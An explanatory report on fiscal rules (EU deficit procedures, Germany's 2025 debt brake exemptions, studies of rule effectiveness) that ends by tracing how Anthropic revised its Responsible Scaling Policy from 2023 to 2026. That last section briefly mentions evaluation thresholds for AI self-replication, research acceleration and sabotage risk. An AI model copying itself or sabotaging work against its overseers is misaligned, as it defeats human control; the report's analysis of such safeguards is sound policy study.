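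The average deficit across the EU will be 3.6 per cent of GDP in 2026 and 3.8 per cent in 2028, above the 3 per cent limit for member states, according to the forecast in B.T.'s *Mens Danmark har overskud vokser EU-landenes underskud markant* (2026). Ten countries are in an excessive deficit procedure, and the Commission has paused eight of these cases (Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Italy, Poland, Romania and Slovakia). Italy may leave the procedure in spring 2027, since its deficit should stay below 3 per cent once the Commission allows for the defence and energy exemption. Spain could enter one at about the same time, according to Euronews' *Bruselas abre la puerta a un expediente a España* (2026).

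### A smaller fine for Bulgaria

In the two remaining cases, Bulgaria and Hungary, the Commission recommended that ministers find that neither had taken effective action. It also proposed a fine for Bulgaria, which had joined the euro only that January. If ministers agree, Bulgaria will be the first euro country to pay a fine for an excessive deficit.

The fine would be small because the EU has cut its penalties. The standard fine used to be 0.2 per cent of GDP. The maximum is now 0.02 per cent, though ministers can impose it again every six months until the country acts, according to 李 (2026), in *保加利亚或成首个因赤字超标受罚的欧元区成员国*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. At that rate, Spain's cancelled fine of €2.16 billion would have been €216 million, and a country would have to ignore the rules for five years before its fines added up to the old one.

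The reasoning is that ministers are more likely to impose a penalty they don't consider excessive. Bulgaria's prime minister, Roumen Radev, gave the same explanation in The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026), saying that the old fines were so large that nobody ever paid one. But size was not the only obstacle, since the Commission rejected even a token fine in 2016.

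The money alone will hardly deter anyone. Bulgaria's deficit should reach about 5 per cent of GDP in 2026, so the fine would equal a hundredth of the deficit's excess over the limit. Radev called the fine financially symbolic but admitted that it would hurt the country's reputation, and complained that the opposition was eagerly using it. A small fine may work mainly by giving a government's opponents grounds to criticise it.

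Radev also called the proposal unfair, and his complaint has some merit. His government took office in May and passed its budget at the end of July. The Commission proposed opening the procedure only in June, and ministers then capped spending growth at 4.2 per cent for the whole of 2026, including the months before his government took office. The government's budget for 2027 would cut the deficit to 4.2 per cent of GDP. But the deficit had been rising since 2024, and an exemption for every new government would be easy to abuse in a country that has changed governments so often.

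Hungary's deficit is larger, and in June the Commission thought it could reach 7 per cent of GDP in 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries*. The Commission waited until the autumn because a new government hoped to unblock EU grants and revise its plans. Hungary still faces no fine, because only euro countries can be fined for their deficits. The EU could suspend some of Hungary's EU funding, a much more expensive penalty that it has never imposed for a breach of the new rules.

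## Germany's 2025 exemptions for defence and infrastructure

After the 2023 ruling, a German government needed a two-thirds majority in both houses of parliament to borrow far beyond the debt brake. In March 2025, the CDU/CSU, the Social Democrats and the Greens secured those majorities in little more than a week. Their constitutional amendment removed the upper limit on borrowing for defence and allowed 500 billion euros of additional borrowing for infrastructure and climate projects.

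### A vote by the outgoing parliament

Germany had elected a new Bundestag on 23 February. The CDU/CSU won under Friedrich Merz, who had promised before the election not to undermine the debt brake, according to Martinez, in *Germany's Merz cools hopes for another debt brake reform*, a Reuters report from July 2026. Within two weeks of the election he had agreed with the Social Democrats to loosen it. But the parties that supported the change would soon be short of votes:

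| | Outgoing Bundestag | New Bundestag |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 733 | 630 |
| Votes needed for two thirds | 489 | 420 |
| CDU/CSU, Social Democrats and Greens | 520 | 413 |

In the new Bundestag, the far-right AfD and the Left together had 216 seats, enough to block any constitutional amendment. The AfD opposed the new debt, while the Left wanted to abolish the debt brake but opposed borrowing for weapons. Merz might have reached a deal with the Left on infrastructure, but was unlikely to reach one on defence.

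Under the Basic Law, the old Bundestag stays in office until the new one first meets, which was due on 25 March. Merz and the Social Democrats therefore put the amendment to the old Bundestag. The AfD, the Left and several individual members asked the Federal Constitutional Court to intervene. The court refused, because the old parliament keeps its full powers until the end of its term. It also declined to delay the vote for members who complained of too little time to study the bill. On 18 March, five days after the first debate, the Bundestag passed the amendment by 512 votes to 206. Three days later the Bundesrat, the upper house, gave it 53 of 69 votes, seven more than it needed.

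The vote was legal, but its legitimacy is more doubtful. Supporters could argue that the three parties still had 65.6 per cent of the seats in the new Bundestag, so voters had hardly turned against them, and that the matter was urgent because the United States had just suspended military aid to Ukraine. But a two-thirds requirement exists to give a large minority a veto, and voters had just elected such a minority. The three parties used the old parliament because they expected the new one to refuse. Merz had also promised his voters the opposite, and he has since acknowledged that the change badly damaged his credibility.

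### Three ways to borrow more

The largest change lets the federal government borrow outside the debt brake for defence and security spending above 1 per cent of GDP. The exemption has no ceiling and no end date.

Suppose a country has a GDP of 4,000 billion euros and spends 60 billion on defence, all of it from taxes. The table shows how much it could borrow outside the limit under three versions of the exemption, in billions of euros:

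| Defence spending | Exempt above 1% of GDP | Exempt above 2% of GDP | Only the increase is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (no change) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 140 | 100 | 60 | 80 |

Under the 1 per cent threshold, the government can borrow 20 billion without buying any extra equipment, and spend the tax revenue that the borrowing frees on something else. Before the vote, Germany's federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, recommended a threshold of 2 per cent in *Circumvention of debt brake puts sound public finances at risk*. It warned that the amendment could lead to more than a trillion euros of new borrowing by 2035, on top of the existing federal debt of 1.7 trillion. The Bundesbank later proposed exempting only defence spending above its 2024 share of GDP, which is close to the last column.

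*Schuldenbremsenreformkommission droht zu scheitern* (2026), a paper by the Green parliamentary group in the Bundestag, puts exempt borrowing for defence and security at about 58 billion euros in 2026. Under government plans, it would rise to about 147 billion by 2030, more than 70 per cent of that year's new debt.

The second change created a twelve-year, 500 billion euro special fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality, with no yearly ceiling. The federal government gets 300 billion for its own investments and the states get 100 billion. The other 100 billion goes to the climate fund that had lost 60 billion in the 2023 ruling. The Greens had demanded this transfer in return for their votes.

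Finally, the states, whose previous limit was zero, can together borrow 0.35 per cent of GDP a year, or about 15 billion euros. The amendment needed the state governments' votes in the Bundesrat, and it gave them both a share of the fund and a new right to borrow. The auditors objected to this combination because states that can borrow need less federal money for their own tasks.

### How much of the money was additional

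The constitution now requires the federal government's share of the fund to pay for additional investment. Additionality means that exempted money pays for things the government would not otherwise have funded. If a transport ministry had planned to repair motorway bridges with 1 billion euros of tax revenue but uses the fund instead, Germany gets the same bridges and the 1 billion in tax revenue becomes available for pensions or tax cuts.

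Clean Energy Wire's *Economists, business leaders warn of misuse one year after Germany adopted €500bn* reports a comparison of investment in 2025 and 2024 by the ifo institute, a Munich economic research body. The fund gave the government an additional 24.3 billion euros, but investment rose by only 1.3 billion. The other 23 billion, or 95 per cent, went to other purposes, because the government had cut investment in the ordinary budget and moved projects into the fund, especially in transport. The German Economic Institute, which private industry sponsors, put the misused share at 86 per cent.

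The first year probably makes the fund look worse than it will over its full life. Parliament did not pass the 2025 budget until September, which left little time to start anything new. The German Council of Economic Experts' *Improving the additionality and investment orientation of the special fund* (2025) looked further ahead and used a different baseline, the financial plan of the previous coalition under Olaf Scholz. These are its figures for planned federal investment, in billions of euros:

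| Year | Ordinary budget, Scholz plan | Ordinary budget, Merz plan | Federal projects in the fund | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 81.0 | 62.7 | 18.9 | +0.6 |
| 2026 | 77.5 | 56.1 | 40.6 | +19.2 |
| 2027 | 77.5 | 48.6 | 38.8 | +9.9 |
| 2028 | 70.9 | 46.9 | 40.1 | +16.1 |

Over the four years, the fund provides 138 billion euros for federal projects, while investment in the ordinary budget falls by 93 billion. About two thirds of the new money therefore replaces investment cut from the ordinary budget, which is bad but much better than 95 per cent. Including the climate fund and the grants to the states, the Council puts the extra investment at 63.9 billion by 2028. Extra borrowing over the same period is 173.1 billion, not counting borrowing under the defence exemption. More than half of the extra investment is grants to the states, and the Council found no rule to stop the states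 from using them for projects they had already planned.

The Council's baseline also has a weakness, because Scholz's coalition collapsed before it could pass its 2025 budget and might never have found the money for its plans. The investment in those plans also included 28.0 billion euros of loans and equity stakes for 2025, compared with 17.3 billion under Merz. Without these items, planned investment in the ordinary budget fell from 53.0 to 45.4 billion euros, which is smaller than the cut in the table.

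The government met the legal test for using the fund, which requires investment to make up at least 10 per cent of the ordinary budget. Its plans showed 10.0 per cent for 2025 and 10.4 per cent for 2026. But the Scholz coalition had planned 10.7 and 12.6 per cent for those years, so a government can cut investment and still pass the test.

The calculation is also generous. It leaves exempt defence spending out of the total budget but still counts the investment within that spending. The definition of investment is nearly as loose as under the golden rule of 1969, and in 2025 it included 6.5 billion euros for guarantees and subsidies to other countries. Without those, the investment share would have been about 8.6 per cent. The test applies to the budget plan, so a government does not fail it by investing less than planned. According to the Greens' paper, even the finance ministry's advisory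 board on investment has criticised the calculation and the use of planned figures.

The federal auditors had asked for a clear additionality condition before the vote, and the Greens, whose votes were needed for the two-thirds majority, got the word "additional" into the constitution. However, the 10 per cent figure that defines "additional" in practice is in an ordinary law, which the governing coalition could pass on its own with a simple majority.

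*Die Zukunftsquote im Bundeshaushalt 2018* (Heinemann, Heinzel and Niebel, September 2026), an analysis for the environmental group WWF, reports that the gap between the special fund and the ordinary budget is still growing. The economist Dirk Meyer told the Bundestag that moving spending between the new pots of debt is inherent in their design, and that the reformed debt brake cannot prevent it.

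### Where deficits and debt are heading

In August 2026 the Bundesbank expected the deficit to rise from 2.8 per cent of GDP in 2025 to around 5 per cent by 2028, and debt from 63.5 to roughly 70 per cent. Defence is the main cause, but tax cuts, higher pensions for mothers and subsidies for electricity grid fees also contribute. The Council of Economic Experts projects debt of 87.6 per cent of GDP in 2035 if the government spends the money as planned.

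The Bundesbank considers temporary borrowing for defence and infrastructure reasonable because Germany's debt is still fairly low by international standards. It worries that the deficit will stay above 4 per cent of GDP permanently. At the growth rate the Bundesbank expects, a permanent deficit of 4 per cent would eventually lead to debt of about 170 per cent of GDP, compared with about 15 per cent under the old federal limit. Germany would need many decades to approach either level.

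The EU rules may restrain Germany first. Soon after the amendment passed, the German Council of Economic Experts wrote in *Harnessing the opportunities of the fiscal package* (2025) that the amendment would be compatible with the EU rules only if most of the money went to investment and the government also made structural reforms. The finance ministry's plans for 2026 show a deficit above 3 per cent of GDP even after subtracting the defence spending that the EU exempts. The European Commission did not open a case, because its own forecast was more favourable.

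The Bundesbank has proposed a return to tighter limits in three stages. The present rules would stay until 2029, with stricter checks on additionality. The threshold above which defence spending is exempt would then rise by half a percentage point a year from 2030, reaching 3.5 per cent of GDP in 2034 and 4 per cent in 2035. A government that spent 3.5 per cent of GDP on defence could borrow 2.5 per cent of GDP under the exemption in 2029, 2 per cent in 2030 and nothing by 2034.

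Under the Bundesbank's proposal, from 2036 the federal government could borrow 0.8 per cent of GDP a year for additional investment. The federal government and the states together could also each borrow 0.1 per cent while debt was above 60 per cent of GDP, and 0.35 per cent once it was below. The total annual limit would be 1 per cent at first and 1.5 per cent later, although the Bundesbank does not expect debt to fall below 60 per cent before the mid-2050s. The proposal would also drop the duty to adopt repayment plans for emergency borrowing, because governments tend to postpone them.

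This is a sensible path, but it leaves the hard budget choices to later governments. Each year's rise in the threshold would require about 22 billion euros of new taxes or savings at today's GDP. A government in 2031 would have strong reasons to seek a delay, although it would need a two-thirds majority if the schedule were in the constitution.

### The commission that could not agree

The coalition had promised a second, more careful reform of the debt brake by the end of 2025 and appointed an expert commission to design it. Every party except the AfD nominated members to the 15-person commission. It started work only in September, so Finance Minister Lars Klingbeil moved its deadline from November to the following spring (osna.fm's *Experts Given More Time for Proposals*).

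By June 2026 they all thought that the present rules do not ensure stable public finances and that the defence exemption should gradually end, according to osna.fm's *Flexible Debt Brake Proposed as Germany Seeks Path to Fiscal Stability*. They also wanted closer monitoring and a transition period after emergencies. They considered a formula that would allow a smaller deficit when debt is high and a larger one when it is low.

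But the members close to the CDU/CSU wanted the constitution to require debt to fall towards 60 per cent of GDP, and those close to the Social Democrats wanted to exempt important investments. They also disagreed on how fast to end the defence exemption. In July n-tv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026) reported that Klingbeil would receive three separate proposals. A week later Merz said the obstacles to another amendment were "extremely high" and that he was not confident of one before the next election. In late August the Bundesbank was still waiting for the commission's report.

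Even if the CDU/CSU, the Social Democrats and the Greens accepted a common proposal despite the commission's disagreement, they would be seven votes short in the Bundestag. They would need votes from the AfD or the Left, and the CDU has ruled out cooperating with either.

### Adaptation or escape

The amendment can be seen as a necessary response to a security threat. Russia was waging a full-scale war in Europe, and Germany could no longer count on American protection. Raising defence spending from about 2 to 3.5 per cent of GDP costs some 65 billion euros a year, which no government could quickly find through taxes or cuts. A constitution that could not be changed in such a situation would be dangerous. Even the Greens, who are among the government's sharper critics, think it was right to loosen the rules for defence for the next few years.

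The threat explains why Germany borrowed more for defence in 2025, but not the form of the exemption. Parliament had capped its 2022 fund for the armed forces at 100 billion euros, and it could have set another cap or an end date. The threat also has little to do with the states' new borrowing rights. Borrowing was not the only way to pay for other priorities, either. The economist Veronika Grimm told the Bundestag that the money was short partly because politicians considered large shifts within the budget too damaging to themselves. Loans meant for infrastructure then helped fill gaps in the ordinary budget.

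Most of the evidence therefore fits the sceptical view that a supermajority protects a rule only until the main parties want to change it, though the two-thirds requirement did give the Greens enough influence to change the terms.

The two-thirds requirement, which protected the old borrowing limit until March 2025, now makes the exemption hard to end for those who want to end it, including every member of the reform commission. An AI risk budget that only a two-thirds vote could change would have the same problem. If governments exempted military AI systems during a crisis and set no end date, restoring the cap later would be as difficult as raising it had been.

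The bond market is the main remaining restraint on defence borrowing. Merz said in July that Germany could stay on its course because its top credit rating was not at risk and it could still borrow on good terms. If that changed, he said, "we would have to slam on the brakes".

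## What statistical studies found about whether fiscal rules work

Germany's old borrowing limit lasted until 2025, but nobody can observe how much the country would have borrowed without it. Economists have tried to estimate the effect of such limits by comparing governments with and without fiscal rules. On average, governments with rules run smaller deficits, but the rules may not be the reason.

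A country can have both a fiscal rule and a low deficit without one causing the other, because voters who dislike debt tend to elect governments that borrow little and to support limits on borrowing. In their survey of the research, *Do fiscal rules matter?*, Brändle and Elsener (2024) add that governments may adopt a rule when they expect to meet it anyway, for instance because their budgets are already recovering from a crisis.

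Suppose ten prudent countries always run a deficit of 1 per cent of GDP and ten others always run 3 per cent, with or without a rule. If eight of the prudent countries and two of the others adopt a rule, the average deficit is 1.4 per cent among countries with a rule and 2.6 per cent among the rest. Comparing these averages would suggest that the rules reduced deficits by 1.2 per cent of GDP, although they had no effect.

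### Correcting for prudence

Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter (2018), in *Do fiscal rules constrain fiscal policy?*, combined the results of 30 studies. They used a meta-regression, which treats each result as a data point and tests which features of a study are associated with larger effects. According to Brändle and Elsener, the paper estimated that a rule reduces the deficit by 1.2 to 1.5 per cent of GDP, though this estimate came from a small group of comparable studies. If the economy grew by 3 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, a government that borrowed 1.2 per cent of GDP less each year would eventually owe about 41 per cent of GDP less.

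But studies that tried to correct for prudence found weaker effects. Heinemann and colleagues also found that journals were more likely than working papers to report that rules worked, which suggests that disappointing results are harder to publish. After they corrected for both problems, the combined evidence was no longer statistically significant, though rules may still have an effect.

Caselli and Reynaud (2019), in *Do Fiscal Rules Cause Better Fiscal Balances?*, used an instrument, something that makes a country more likely to adopt a rule but has no other connection with its budget. They chose neighbouring countries' rules, because governments imitate one another. In their data on 142 countries from 1985 to 2015, countries with rules had lower deficits, but the link disappeared when they used the instrument. It reappeared when they looked at how well a rule was designed, including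 its legal basis, monitoring and procedure for correcting breaches. Moving from a fairly weak design to a better one improved the budget balance by 0.6 per cent of GDP.

The instrument is open to doubt because neighbours often go through the same recessions, and countries preparing for the euro adopted rules and cut deficits at the same time. Badinger and Reuter, whose work Brändle and Elsener also describe, instead used features of each country's political system as instruments. They found that stricter rules improved budgets in a sample of 74 countries.

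Economists also disagree about how much a rule's legal status matters. *Balanced Budget Rules and Fiscal Outcomes* (Asatryan, Castellón and Stratmann, 2016) used data going back to the nineteenth century and found that constitutional balanced-budget rules lowered debt by about 11 per cent of GDP on average, but found no similar effect for rules in ordinary law. López-Villavicencio (2024) found that EU countries with a constitutional rule did no better than countries that simply complied with a limit on the budget balance, and concluded that strong rules are not necessary for fiscal discipline. But countries that comply are already disciplined, so this comparison cannot show what a constitutional rule would do for the others.

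Alonso and colleagues report that countries with stronger rules have more fiscal discipline. However, prudence could also explain this correlation, because a government that intends to respect a limit has little reason to resist strict enforcement.

### Italian towns freed from a rule

Italy provided a cleaner test. In 1999 the national government imposed fiscal rules on municipalities, and in 2001 it relaxed them for towns with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. Grembi, Nannicini and Troiano (2016), in *Do Fiscal Rules Matter?*, compared towns just below the threshold with towns just above it, because these towns were much alike and had not chosen their rules.

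A comparison after 2001 alone could mislead if something else also changes at 5,000 inhabitants, such as the mayor's salary. They therefore subtracted the gap that had existed before the change:

effect = (deficit below − deficit above, after 2001) − (deficit below − deficit above, before 2001)

If the smaller towns' deficits were 10 euros per resident higher than the larger towns' before 2001 and 30 euros higher afterwards, relaxing the rule added 20 euros per resident.

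Grembi and colleagues found that the freed towns went from balanced budgets to deficits, mainly by cutting property and income taxes. The effect was larger where more parties sat on the council, which is consistent with the common-pool problem. It was also larger where the mayor could run for re-election. That is harder to reconcile with Alesina and Tabellini's model, in which politicians borrow more when they are less likely to stay in office. The towns also became worse at planning. In another study that Brändle and Elsener describe, Picchio and Santolini found that errors in revenue forecasts were 26 per cent larger in towns just below the threshold than in towns just above it.

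This is probably the best evidence that a fiscal rule can change what governments do. But the towns had not written the rule and could not repeal it, so the result is more encouraging for a regulator's cap on AI developers than for a limit that a parliament sets for itself.

### A synthetic Switzerland

No country without a debt brake closely matches Switzerland, so Pfeil and Feld (2016), in *Does the Swiss Debt Brake Induce Sound Federal Finances?*, compared it with a weighted average of other countries. They used a method called synthetic control, choosing the weights so that the average matched Switzerland as closely as possible before the brake began in 2003, and treated any later gap as the brake's effect. They estimated that the brake improved the budget balance by about 3.6 per cent of GDP on average over five years, but found no clear result for debt.

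An improvement of 3.6 per cent of GDP is surprisingly large for a federal government that spends only about a tenth of GDP. The estimate probably depends heavily on what happened in the comparison countries. Switzerland adopted the brake after a decade of unusually large deficits, so its budget might have recovered without it.

Salvi, Schaltegger and Schmid (2018), in *Do Fiscal Rules Cause Lower Debt?*, applied the same method to Swiss federal debt. According to Brändle and Elsener, the study found that the brake, introduced in 2003, had lowered the debt by 19.7 per cent of GDP after seven years, with no sign that the debt had moved to the cantons. By 2010, however, the financial crisis had just pushed up debt in many rich countries, so part of the estimated effect may reflect a milder crisis in Switzerland. Salvi and colleagues also caution that the result may not carry over to countries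 with a different culture and political institutions.

The choice of method affects the results. *Individual Treatment Effects of Budget Balance Rules* (Caselli, Stoehlker and Wingender, 2020) applied a method related to synthetic control to a large sample of countries and found that budget balances improved by around 3 per cent on average after a country adopted a budget balance rule. Caselli also co-wrote the earlier paper in which the average effect disappeared.

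### When a ceiling becomes a target

An average can also combine opposite effects. Caselli and Wingender (2018), in *Bunching at 3 Percent*, compared the deficits of EU countries with an estimate of what they would have been without the 3 per cent limit. With the limit, there were fewer large deficits but also fewer surpluses, and 20 per cent more budgets had deficits near the limit.

The limit therefore seems to have restrained heavy borrowers but drawn some cautious governments towards it. One plausible reason for the second effect is that a finance minister who wants a surplus finds it harder to refuse requests for money when everyone knows the rules permit a deficit of 3 per cent.

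The EU's margin for error had a similar effect. From 2011, a government counted as broadly compliant if it missed its target for the structural balance or for spending growth by no more than 0.5 per cent of GDP. In the following years, the average shortfall among governments that missed these targets moved towards 0.5 per cent.

A cap on AI risk could also become a target. Suppose each of five developers is allowed to add 2 hundredths of a percentage point of risk a year. Without the cap, two reckless developers would add 8 each and three cautious ones would add 1 each, for a total of 19. If all five move to their allowance, the total falls to 10. But if all five would otherwise have been cautious, moving to the allowance doubles the total from 5 to 10. A cautious developer might well use its full allowance, because it could tell critics that the regulator had approved that level of risk.

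### Hidden debt and lost investment

If a government reports a deficit of 3 billion euros but its debt rises by 5 billion, economists call the other 2 billion a stock-flow adjustment. Some adjustments are legitimate, as when a government borrows to build up its cash reserves. Others conceal a deficit. For example, a government that covers a state railway's losses with 2 billion euros may try to record the payment as a share purchase, which adds to its debt but not to its deficit.

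von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, found that the EU's rules had led governments to use stock-flow adjustments to hide deficits. They were testing a model in which a government weighs the damage to its reputation from creative accounting against the economic cost of obeying the rule. A minister can usually defend any single adjustment, so the evidence comes from the pattern across countries and years. Evasion is not inevitable, however. Brändle and Elsener cite research on the Swiss cantons that found no sign of governments moving spending into special funds to escape their rules.

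Governments can also meet a limit by cutting investment, as supporters of golden rules feared. Brändle and Elsener summarise a study of 75 countries by Ardanaz and colleagues, which found that public investment fell by an average of 10 per cent when a government with a rigid rule reduced its deficit by at least 2 per cent of GDP. Investment also fell in countries with no rule, so rigid rules were not the only cause. The study found no such fall where rules had escape clauses, adjusted for the business cycle or treated investment separately.

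### How often governments comply

The International Monetary Fund paper *Fiscal Guardrails against High Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* (Acalin, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) put average compliance with fiscal rules at about 60 per cent. Four years after the pandemic, about 40 per cent of advanced economies and 60 per cent of emerging and developing ones still had deficits above their limits, typically by 2 to 2.5 per cent of GDP. In most countries debt was also above its ceiling, by an average of 25 per cent of GDP. Many escape clauses set no time limit, and governments often extended suspensions of the rules by three or four years after the shock had passed.

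A compliance rate depends on whether the legal suspension of a rule counts as compliance. The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* ignores legal exceptions and checks only whether governments met the EU's numerical limits on deficits, debt, structural balances and spending growth. Between 1998 and 2021, governments complied in just over half of all cases. The rate was 67 per cent for countries with low debt and 33 per cent for those with debt above 90 per cent of GDP.

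More recent figures are no better. In 2025, eleven of the 27 member states exceeded the deficit limit and twelve exceeded the debt limit, according to Statement's *Most EU Countries Breach Deficit and Debt Rules* (2026). The EU IFI Network's *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026) surveyed national fiscal watchdogs that winter, and just over a quarter thought their country was likely to keep fully to its spending limit for 2026.

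Compliance is a poor measure of whether a fiscal rule works. If a 3 per cent limit leads a government to run a deficit of 4 per cent of GDP each year instead of 6, the rule has a large effect even though the government breaks it every year. A government that would have run a deficit of 1 per cent anyway complies every year without the rule having any effect. Reuter (2015), in *National numerical fiscal rules*, examined 23 rules in 11 EU countries and found that governments often broke them but tended to move back towards the limit afterwards.

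Political opponents may be one reason fiscal rules work. Brändle and Elsener report a study of 69 countries in which Hansen found that fiscal rules and transparency improved budgets where political competition was strong, and that credit ratings did not explain the improvement. This fits the German case, where the opposition took the climate fund to court, better than it fits Jonung and Debrun's hope that lenders would discipline governments. But lenders do seem to respond to how rules are designed. Acalin and colleagues estimate that rules with strong procedures for correcting breaches reduce the extra interest a government pays, compared with safer borrowers, by 0.3 to 0.75 percentage points.

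### Good years and rare crises

Governments comply with fiscal rules most when compliance is easiest. In 2007, just before the financial crisis, more than 80 per cent of EU countries met the deficit and debt limits. Far fewer met the structural balance rule, which was meant to correct for the boom. The European Fiscal Board (2026) saw early signs of the same problem under the EU's new rules, because some governments seemed to be raising their spending paths when growth exceeded expectations.

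Most of these studies estimate a rule's average effect over the years in their data, most of which are ordinary. Pfeil and Feld's data end in 2007, so their result cannot show how the Swiss would have treated the brake in a severe crisis. Asatryan and colleagues found that constitutional rules make a debt crisis less likely. But a debt crisis usually follows years of heavy borrowing, so a rule can help prevent one by working in ordinary years. Their finding is therefore weaker evidence that a parliament will keep to its limit once a crisis has begun.

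Statistics would be even less help in judging a cap on catastrophic AI risk. If a cap reduced the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent, the chance of getting through ten years safely would rise from 95.1 to 99.0 per cent. Because a safe decade would be almost as likely without the cap as with it, a regulator who saw one would learn very little about whether the cap had worked.

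## How AI developers have revised their own risk limits, 2023 to 2026

No government or AI developer has adopted a binding AI risk budget, so there is no compliance record to study. The nearest equivalent is the history of developers' frontier safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to a model's capabilities but do not limit total risk. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the AI policy research group GovAI, Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and eleven other companies followed. A company can rewrite its own framework without approval from voters, a parliament or its competitors, and Anthropic had published nine versions of its framework by July 2026.

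### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, added filters and security for models that could help people with modest resources build chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left the higher levels mostly undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. The company would pause if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

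The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI would help to stop it. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case it would also press the US government to regulate. Competitive industries normally include some less careful companies, so the exception no longer required an emergency. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to pause as binding.

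Anthropic also adjusted its thresholds and tests as its models improved. In the first version of its policy, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards automatically. From 2024 it triggered only further tests. Anthropic extended the maximum interval between rounds of testing from three months to six after finishing one round three days late, one of several small lapses listed in Anthropic (2026). In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, the company stopped requiring them to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders.

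These three changes all made the policy easier to comply with, though each had a defensible reason. The three-month deadline had led to hurried tests, for instance, and few employees were in a position to steal a model. Anthropic also added thresholds, including one for AI systems that speed up AI research. Under the ASL-3 requirement, the company had to build better filters against biological weapons before it could release its next models.

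### Removing the promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause. The main reason Anthropic (2026) gave was a collective action problem, much like the common-pool problem in public spending. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

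Anthropic had also found its thresholds ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. The company had hoped that governments would act once a model crossed a threshold, but the results were too ambiguous to persuade them, and American policy had moved towards competitiveness. Some of the strongest safeguards were also more than any single company could implement alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was not currently possible.

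Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise, and Williams and Freund report complaints that it had let people believe its commitment was more binding than it was. The criticism is largely fair. The 2024 exception already covered the case of a careless competitor, and Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The company removed the limit in case it became too burdensome, much as the EU kept its borrowing limits suspended in 2022 in case a downturn came. In its defence, Anthropic announced the change openly and before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its commitment.

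Williams and Freund thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would use it as an excuse. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought that keeping the promise while relying on the exception would have given it a reason to argue that each increase in risk was small. They concluded that it was better to be honest about the constraints, especially since version 3.0 added regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals. They added that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework".

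The old policy had another perverse effect. Declaring a threshold crossed could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even to pause, so it had an incentive not to declare it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher. If so, the company would have had to publish a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It decided that the model could not, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Version 3.0 then dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, which Anthropic has since redefined twice:

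| Version in force from | What counts as crossing the AI research threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher (a second, higher threshold covers a dramatic acceleration of progress) |
| February 2026 | A model can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |
| April 2026 | AI capabilities as a whole improve twice as fast, and not merely researchers' productivity |
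| July 2026 | The same, but only if progress is really speeding up, and not just faster than it would be without AI |

(Since at least July, a model that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost would also cross the threshold.)

In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, so a measure that combines them grows ninefold. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, which is 81-fold growth (9 × 9). If growth would have slowed to threefold without AI's help, and AI kept it at ninefold, AI would have doubled the pace of progress, but the threshold would not be crossed under the July wording. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, which is absent in this case.

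The distinction is sensible, but the company drew it when it was already close to the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in August that he expected developers to modify or otherwise ignore a threshold whenever crossing it seemed harmless, and to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds had missed.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was apparently still current in early December. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what Anthropic recommends to the whole industry. Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to protect more capable models with security strong enough to stop most theft by foreign states, but this is now only a recommendation.

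Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

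Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. That is probably the most likely situation, and the one where a developer would lose the most by pausing. If five developers adopted these commitments and one had weak safeguards, the other four would not have to delay. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It remains free to pause in any case, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

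Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of independent trustees who help choose the company's directors. Anthropic must publish the new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect, but there is no waiting period and the trustees cannot veto the changes. They can veto some decisions made under the policy. If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model largely because competitors' models are just as risky, both the board and the trust must approve the report that justifies this. Anthropic therefore needs less consent to rewrite the policy than to rely on that argument.

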